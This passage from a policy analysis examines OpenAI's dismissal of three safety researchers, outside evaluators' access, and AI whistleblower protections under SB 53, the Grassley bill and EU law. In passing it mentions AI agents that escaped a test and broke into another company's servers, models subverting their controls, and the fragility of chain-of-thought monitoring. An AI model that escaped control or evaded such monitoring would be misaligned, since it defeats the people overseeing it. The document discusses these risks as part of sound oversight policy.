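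Wang's account should be the easiest to verify, because IT requests and opened emails usually leave records. Korbak's and Balesni's cases depend more on judgement, because a manager can approve of a conversation in general and still object to something said in it. According to the letter, Balesni "checked in with his reporting line", which does not necessarily mean that his managers approved each thing he shared.

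The two sides contradict each other less directly than the headlines suggested. OpenAI could believe that it dismissed Korbak for how he handled information, while Korbak believes that it punished him for doing safety work properly, and both could be describing the same messages to METR. Koch's piece treats the dismissals as punishment for sharing information with evaluators, which goes beyond the evidence because OpenAI has not confirmed that reason for any of them. But OpenAI's statement that safety was not the issue does not settle the matter either, because it described the reason in general terms and left out the facts outsiders would need to judge it.

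### Whether the third principle would have protected them

The researchers worked on risk in the sense that Saunders gave the term. Agents that escape from a test and break into another company's servers have already caused harm. Balesni's work on the monitorability of a model's "chain of thought" concerns harm that could come later. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it to catch a model planning something it should not. Developers may lose this safeguard if they adopt designs whose reasoning nobody can read.

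OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said publicly that this kind of monitoring was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", so OpenAI seems unlikely to have dismissed Balesni simply for holding the same opinion. It more likely dismissed him because of the people he discussed it with or the details he gave them.

It is less certain that the three were *raising* concerns. Korbak was dealing with an investigator his employer had brought in, which is very different from contacting a reporter. Read literally, the third principle protects an employee who brings a concern to METR but does not address one who answers METR's questions. That would be odd, because an investigator learns most from people who answer fully. The signatories' broader request for a culture of open criticism covers Korbak better than their list of permitted audiences does.

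Opening an executive's email, by contrast, does not raise a concern with anyone, so the third principle does not apply if that was the only reason for Wang's dismissal. It would apply only if the email was a pretext, as the three allege in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The known facts do not show whether it was. Proof would require something like evidence that a colleague made a similar mistake and kept the job.

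METR fits the letter's description of an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and OpenAI would find this hard to dispute after choosing METR to investigate its most serious incident. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy does not cover reports to METR, so Korbak's permission to talk to METR came from his job. If OpenAI decided that he had gone beyond what his job allowed, he had no other protection.

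Balesni's contacts are harder to classify. He was trying to get rival AI companies to promise jointly to keep their ability to monitor their models. The third principle would let him discuss the danger with anyone, including the public, but a leaked trade secret does the most damage when it reaches a rival. His statement that he removed sensitive details is therefore central to his defence, and outsiders cannot check it without seeing the documents.

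Nothing published shows whether any of them revealed a trade secret. OpenAI's term, "sensitive information", is far broader. It could cover both the design of an unreleased model and an embarrassing message about how slowly the company noticed the break-in, but the third principle would let staff reveal only the message. Even a trade secret would probably not have reached rivals if METR had agreed to keep it confidential. The leak to The Information comes closest to revealing a trade secret, since it concerned a model's design. The researchers say they had no motive to leak it because the article undermined their attempt to get companies to limit such designs.

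The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI refers to "clear policies" and "established company procedures". The researchers say the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both accounts can be partly true, because a company may have an old, clear rule against sharing confidential material without permission but no rule about what its liaison may tell an investigator who needs such material. The policies in force in August, with the dates of any changes, would settle this. Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 also raised the problem of where confidentiality begins, but he was sharing notes with researchers on his own initiative, while Korbak's assignment required him to share information.

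### The claimed chilling effect

The letter's main complaint is about the effect on the people who stayed. "If conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal," the three wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Someone who does not know where the line is will stay well away from it. A researcher might leave a problem out of a call with METR, or ask a lawyer before every message, even when the company would not have objected. People who speak up could lose their job, while the harm from keeping quiet falls mostly on others, so a small risk of dismissal could silence a good deal of useful criticism.

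OpenAI replied that its work required "a high degree of trust", ABC News reported, and this suggests a different danger. Achiam had argued in 2024 that colleagues would exclude safety staff who might reveal what they heard, and a company that ignored real breaches could create that problem. Firm enforcement might therefore help keep safety researchers included, but only if the rest of the staff know what the breach was. An unexplained dismissal may frighten careful employees as much as careless ones, even if OpenAI had good grounds for it. The company could have reduced this effect by publishing the rule it applied, without revealing anything private about the three. The researchers asked for something similar when they urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

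So far the evidence for a chilling effect comes mainly from the three dismissed researchers, who had an interest in the answer and no longer worked at the company. They presumably still heard from former colleagues, but people who contact a dismissed friend are likely to be among the most worried. Forlini reported in the same week that staff were arguing about the dismissals inside OpenAI, so they had not stopped speaking altogether. But arguing with colleagues about a dismissal is safer than telling an evaluator an awkward fact, which is what the researchers' claim directly concerns.

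An anonymous survey of OpenAI's safety staff would be the best evidence of whether the dismissals made them afraid to criticise the company, especially if it had asked the same questions before October. Separate counts of named and anonymous concerns would also help, because a sudden move to anonymous reports would suggest fear even if the total stayed the same. METR could compare how quickly and fully OpenAI's staff answered its questions before and after the dismissals. A fall in critical posts would be harder to interpret, because staff might have had less to criticise or less time.

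Wang said that the three "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". In January the company had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. The order of events is consistent with retaliation but does not establish it. Safety staff object to products as part of their jobs, so almost any dismissal among them will follow an objection. Employees deciding whether to speak may still see a pattern, and OpenAI has given them little information to check whether it is real.

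### The rules for outside evaluators in November

On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described two irreconcilable accounts. The next substantial change came in November and concerned what OpenAI's staff may tell outside evaluators. The researchers had said in their letter that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow what evaluators could see. OpenAI denied that it was abandoning its commitment, and on 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

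METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR may set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research, which Balesni helped to found, is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

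These agreements give outsiders real access to unreleased models and training records, but much less access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thought interviews mattered because employees "tell you what you're missing".

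Apollo's team may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. The third principle was written for employees who fear a manager's reaction, and they could hardly use this route.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a further restriction on what Apollo may publish. Apollo may use what it learns in discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours and misremembered remarks, but it also lets OpenAI block any claim supported only by an employee's word, such as that a manager cut a test short. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

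OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more of its staff. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but judged that it fell short of Altman's September pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. The lack of standards gives some support to Korbak's claim that the rules were unsettled during the summer, although investigating one incident differs from having a team work inside the company. The programme's rules are clearer than the ones Korbak describes, so a future liaison will at least know more about who may speak to an evaluator, but they are much tighter than the third principle would allow.

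Apollo Research secured one useful right, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". It can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and how it affects the conclusions. If Apollo records a refusal in either of its two planned public reports, outsiders will learn that an employee said something OpenAI would not confirm, though perhaps not what it was.

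## The letter's influence on whistleblower law

OpenAI can decline to renew the agreements it negotiated with METR and Apollo Research, but a statute binds a company whether it agrees or not. California has had a whistleblower law for AI companies since January 2026, and members of Congress have proposed federal versions. Lawmakers in both places have accepted the signatories' argument that a risk can justify a warning even if nobody has broken a law. They have not protected employees who give that warning to the public.

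### How the letter reached lawmakers

On 8 August 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Sam Altman about whistleblowing at OpenAI. Their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2024) mentions the employees' open letter but cites Kevin Roose's article as the source. They wanted to know whether "federal intervention may be necessary", and asked how many reports OpenAI's hotline had received, how many had reached the board and whether the company had disciplined anyone who used the hotline.

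The open letter was only one of their reasons for writing. They also cited OpenAI's exit papers and a July 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. In it, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements illegally required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Either of these could have persuaded Congress to act without the open letter.

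California's SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, already contained whistleblower protections when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, four months before the letter. The final version protected reports to state officials about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law. It also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly to which models it would regulate.

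Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of academics, which provides the best evidence of the letter's influence. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite the letter by name in their section on whistleblowers. They also make the letter's main legal point, that an action may clearly be risky without violating any existing law, and give their own example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. They therefore suggest that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of whistleblower reports. Lawrence Lessig, who had advised the signatories, and Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed their letter, both reviewed a draft of the report.

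Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) names the California report and repeats, almost word for word, its description of whistleblower protections as "key instruments to increase transparency". The statute does not mention the letter, so the documented link between the two is the report. That link is only partial, because SB 53's sponsor introduced the bill in January 2025, before the report appeared. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025), a Time article, describes the protections as a response to concerns from staff at companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

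The evidence that the letter influenced Congress is weaker. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill uses the letter's argument but does not cite the letter. One co-sponsor, Chris Coons, said he had long worried that technology companies know much more about their products' risks than regulators, researchers and the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). The letter's signatories started from the same premise, but Coons had already applied it to other technology companies. As background to the bill, the Office of Senator Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites Grassley's own 2024 letter to Altman about non-disclosure agreements.

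The Grassley bill had not reached a vote by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment improves on the original bill by adding contractors, but the original bill already covers independent contractors.

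The House approved its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, were still comparing the House's text with one from a Senate committee. A third proposal, the bipartisan Great American AI Act, has a whistleblower section and was still a draft in August. Its protections came after the letter, but that alone is not evidence that the letter influenced them. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that Congress had enacted any of the three.

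### How serious a danger must be

The Grassley bill protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Congress has used this phrase for decades in the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Courts consider how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is, though Sayidali and colleagues note that they have not required a catastrophe. A general fear that AI may end badly would probably fail this test, but a warning that a particular model gives usable instructions for attacking water systems would have a good chance of passing.

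SB 53 does require the prospect of one. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

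- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

An employee may report the risk before anyone is hurt. But the threshold excludes many concerns that would count as risk-related under the third principle. For example, someone who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in could have relied on this part of SB 53 only if they reasonably expected damage on that scale. Gradual harms such as deeper inequality or widespread manipulation are excluded because they do not come from a single incident. Saunders's example of a company whose staff do not care whether its AI is fair would not qualify under either text, unless the unfairness also broke a relevant law.

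### The third principle and the three laws

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum protections that each member country must write into its own law, and the AI Act extends those protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

| | Third principle | SB 53 | Grassley bill | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People covered** | Current and former employees | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders and others with a work-related connection |
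| **Concerns covered** | Any risk-related concern | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of California's AI transparency rules | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; breaches of federal law involving AI; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws |
| **Permitted audience** | The public, the board, regulators or an independent expert organisation | California's attorney general; federal authorities; managers; certain colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; managers and colleagues with power to act | Internal channels; public authorities; the public in some cases |
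| **Public disclosure** | Yes, at once | No | No | Yes, under conditions |
| **Trade secrets** | Staff must protect them | No specific rule for the employee; officials must consider them before passing a report on | No rule | Staff may reveal them if this is necessary to expose a breach and they meet the Directive's other conditions |

OpenAI acknowledges the Directive's conditions for public disclosure in its appendix for European staff. People normally have to report to the authorities first and give them three months to take appropriate action, or six in justified cases. They can go public at once if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent or manifest, or that going to the authorities would risk retaliation or achieve little.

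The Directive gives staff more freedom to disclose trade secrets than the letter's third principle, which protects such secrets without exception. American law offers a narrower immunity than the Directive. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from trade-secret liability when they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not protect disclosures to reporters or to outside evaluators such as METR.

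The words "violation of law" may also exclude the warnings that the signatories most wanted to protect. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous but legal may have no immunity for giving its technical details to a regulator. The Grassley bill protects only "lawful" acts of disclosure, so a company could argue that revealing the secret was unlawful and therefore unprotected. The employee could reply that the bill defines a failure to respond to a serious danger as an "AI violation". Congress could settle the matter by extending the immunity to every disclosure that the bill protects.

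### One warning under each law

Suppose a researcher at a large AI company tests models for biological risks and concludes that one due for release next week would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Her managers have followed the company's published safety procedure, considered her objection and overruled it, without breaking any law. She tells a regulator, then METR, then a reporter. The third principle would protect all three conversations as long as she revealed no trade secrets.

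Under SB 53 she could safely tell California's attorney general or a federal authority, because her job is to assess this kind of risk and a pathogen could plausibly kill more than 50 people. An engineer on another team with the same evidence would not have this protection. SB 53 would not protect either of them for talking to METR or the reporter, because the statute doesn't list them as permitted audiences.

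If Congress passed the Grassley bill, the researcher and the engineer could report their concerns to a federal regulator or a member of Congress, even if they expected the pathogen to kill ten people instead of 50. But they would need to reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond appropriately, and the company would point to the review in which it considered her objection. The bill would not protect disclosures to METR or the reporter, so it would not have protected what Korbak told METR before his dismissal.

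In the European Union, the researcher would have no protection if she believed the company had complied with every rule. But she might well have grounds to suspect a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Directive protects people who reasonably believe what they report is true, even if they turn out to be wrong. She could therefore tell the authorities that the company had not done enough about the risk. She could probably also tell the reporter at once, because the release was a week away and the danger was imminent.

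Her conversation with METR is harder to classify under the Directive. METR is not a public authority, and a private call does not put information in the public domain. Unless the company had appointed METR to receive internal reports, the Directive might protect what she told a newspaper but not what she told METR in confidence. The signatories avoided this odd result by including an independent expert organisation among the proposed recipients of concerns.

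### Why the American texts leave out the public

Both American texts protect some concerns even if no law has been broken. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers this the most important feature of the Grassley bill. Neither text protects warnings to the public. The Whistleblower Protection Act, from which Grassley took the danger standard, has no such restriction. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post in 2003 that a shortage of officers was endangering the public. In 2010 a federal appeals court treated her safety warning as a protected disclosure.

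The omission probably comes from the private-sector law that Grassley used as a model. His bill's list of audiences closely resembles the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, whose whistleblower section he co-wrote after the Enron fraud. That law protects reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors. Grassley combined this list with a definition of danger taken from public-sector whistleblower law. Nothing in the bill suggests that he considered public warnings about AI and rejected them.

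California also partly met the public's need for information by putting duties on companies. Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and no frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking the kind of safety promise that Jacob Hilton worried about in 2024 can now be illegal in California, with a penalty of up to $1 million. An employee can then report it as an ordinary violation of law, without having to prove a danger to more than 50 people, but the public still depends on the state to act on the report.

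### Do existing laws already protect these warnings?

Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, thought the signatories had underestimated existing law. In about 45 states, including California, a court may find that a dismissal violated public policy even if the employee did not report a crime. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024), Kohn said this protection should cover an AI developer with a valid concern about a catastrophic impact.

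Sayidali and colleagues write that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as an exception. They and Kohn may be describing different kinds of law, since public-policy exceptions come largely from court decisions, while whistleblower statutes set out in advance which reports they protect. Kohn may be right that a dismissed AI researcher could win a case under a public-policy exception. But courts in California and elsewhere usually require a policy rooted in an existing law, which is hard to find for a new kind of risk. The researcher would also have to sue to find out whether the exception applied. Kohn was talking about concerns raised with the authorities, so even on his view the exceptions do not establish a right to tell the press.

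### Criticism of SB 53 and the federal bills

Critics of SB 53 object mainly to how few people it covers. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The Assembly made major changes on 5 September 2025, according to an analysis from the California Legislature, little more than a week before the final vote. The California Assembly warned in an analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

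The final text of SB 53 supports the criticism. Its special protections apply only to employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers. SB 53's protections don't cover an engineer who discovers a danger by accident, although California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53.

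SB 53 gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. Companies may not use contracts to prevent the disclosures it protects, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported. An employee who sues need only show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge deciding whether to temporarily block a dismissal must also consider its chilling effect on colleagues. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, is critical overall but praises the requirement that companies tell staff about their rights.

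Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the Grassley bill but find several gaps. They want to delete the condition that a company failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger. No other federal whistleblower law has this condition, and a company could cite almost any response, however superficial, as a defence. They would also cover the staff of outside evaluators, who often work with AI companies under partnerships rather than employment contracts.

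Several of their other proposals concern pressures that keep staff from making a report at all. The bill makes any waiver of its protections unenforceable, but it does not stop companies from writing broad confidentiality agreements that employees may believe and obey. It offers double back pay without saying whether this includes equity, which Gitau and colleagues cite an estimate putting at roughly half of an Anthropic engineer's pay. That omission is surprising after OpenAI's treatment of vested equity in 2024. The bill also does nothing for employees whose visas depend on their employer.

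Gitau and colleagues propose conditions for public disclosure similar to the Directive's. Staff could go public if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious, but they could never disclose classified information. These conditions would still be stricter than the third principle, which would let staff go public immediately.

### The case for confidential channels

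A public warning can do harm. An employee who describes a weakness in a model's safeguards may show attackers how to exploit it, and a company cannot get a trade secret back once a rival has read it. California's legislature gave a similar reason for exempting employees' reports from public-records law, saying they might contain information that could threaten public safety. Bommasani and colleagues write that companies can share sensitive commercial information with a government at little risk if officials keep it secure.

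These are good reasons to keep dangerous technical details and trade secrets confidential, but much weaker reasons to hide that a company skipped a safety test, since disclosing that helps neither attackers nor competitors. Confidential reporting also depends on officials having the time and knowledge to act. SB 53 does not require California's attorney general to investigate each report, and the annual summaries that begin in 2027 will be anonymised and aggregated. Bommasani and colleagues themselves note that journalists, academics and civil society are often among the first to identify harms from technology, partly because governments have limited resources.

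Past cases suggest that many whistleblowers try more than one channel. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined cases from 1978 to 2020. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last one outside. "Outside" includes regulators as well as the press, and the sample came from lists of famous cases, so these figures do not show how many AI employees would go to the press. They do support planning for early reports that fail, as the Directive does. Under SB 53 or the Grassley bill, an employee whose report to a regulator went unanswered could try another official but would have no protection for telling the public.
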